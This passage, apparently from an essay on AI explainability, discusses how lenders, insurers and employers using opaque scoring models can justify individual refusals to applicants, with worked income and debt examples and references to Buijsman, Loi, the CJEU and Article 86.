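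The lender could copy the insurer by approving everyone who scores 0.5 or more and passing the rest to loan officers who don't see the score. The refused applicant would then get the officer's reasons. How practical this is depends on who applies. If applicants were spread evenly over both scales, the officers would assess 77% of them, and the model would save little work.

The officers might also be less independent than they look, because an officer who knows the procedure can infer that any application on their desk got a low score. The insurer presents these claims to employees as complicated ones that need human attention, which may help, but a lender would have to check that its officers approve a fair number of the applications the model didn't approve.

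Buijsman says that approved claims need no explanation. That is plausible for insurance and loans, where approving one person usually doesn't disadvantage other applicants, but it isn't true of jobs. If an employer's AI automatically accepts eight candidates for ten places, the other candidates have to compete for the remaining two, and they can reasonably ask why those eight were accepted.

### Can an institution answer for a system that has no reasons?

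Many lenders will use a model to refuse applicants, and they might meet their obligations by explaining why they use it. Michele Loi and colleagues, and Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that organisations publish a system's goals, how its designers turned those goals into specifications, and how well it meets them. That information gives people grounds to object to the system as a whole. Buijsman now thinks it leaves them without a way to challenge individual decisions, which can be wrong even when the system is acceptable.

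Some procedures allow only a general justification. If a school allocates places by lottery, it can explain why it uses a lottery and show that the draw was fair, but it can't give a child who lost a reason for losing rather than winning. Nobody thinks the school has withheld something. The loan model is different because its result depends on facts about the applicant. The lender can say how it used those facts, and if it used them against the applicant, it ought to be able to say why they should count.

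A lender can explain a decision even if its model has no reasons of its own. The CJEU's ruling and Article 86 both place the duty to explain on organisations, not their software. Similarly, a clerk can apply a rule whose purpose only the head office knows, and we then expect the head office to defend the rule.

How much the lender must defend depends on which factors affected the decision. For the applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, the deduction for a high total didn't matter, since the lender would have refused the loan without it. The lender can justify this refusal by saying that it wants borrowers' income to exceed their debt by a certain margin, so that they can keep up their payments if something goes wrong. The applicant may disagree, but the lender has given them a reason they can argue with.

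By contrast, an applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.6 has a margin of 0.4, well above the basic 0.25. The lender refuses them only because of the deduction for a high total. The model's overall accuracy is a reason to use it, but not a reason to count a high total against this applicant, because a model without the deduction might be just as accurate.

If the lender has evidence that people with high totals repay less often, it can adopt the deduction as its own policy and give that evidence as its reason. The applicant could then reply, for instance, that the evidence comes from one firm that closed. If the lender has no such evidence, it has no reason to give this applicant, and it should drop the deduction or let an officer decide the case. With a large network, the lender may not know which pattern made the difference, in which case it can't defend relying on that pattern.
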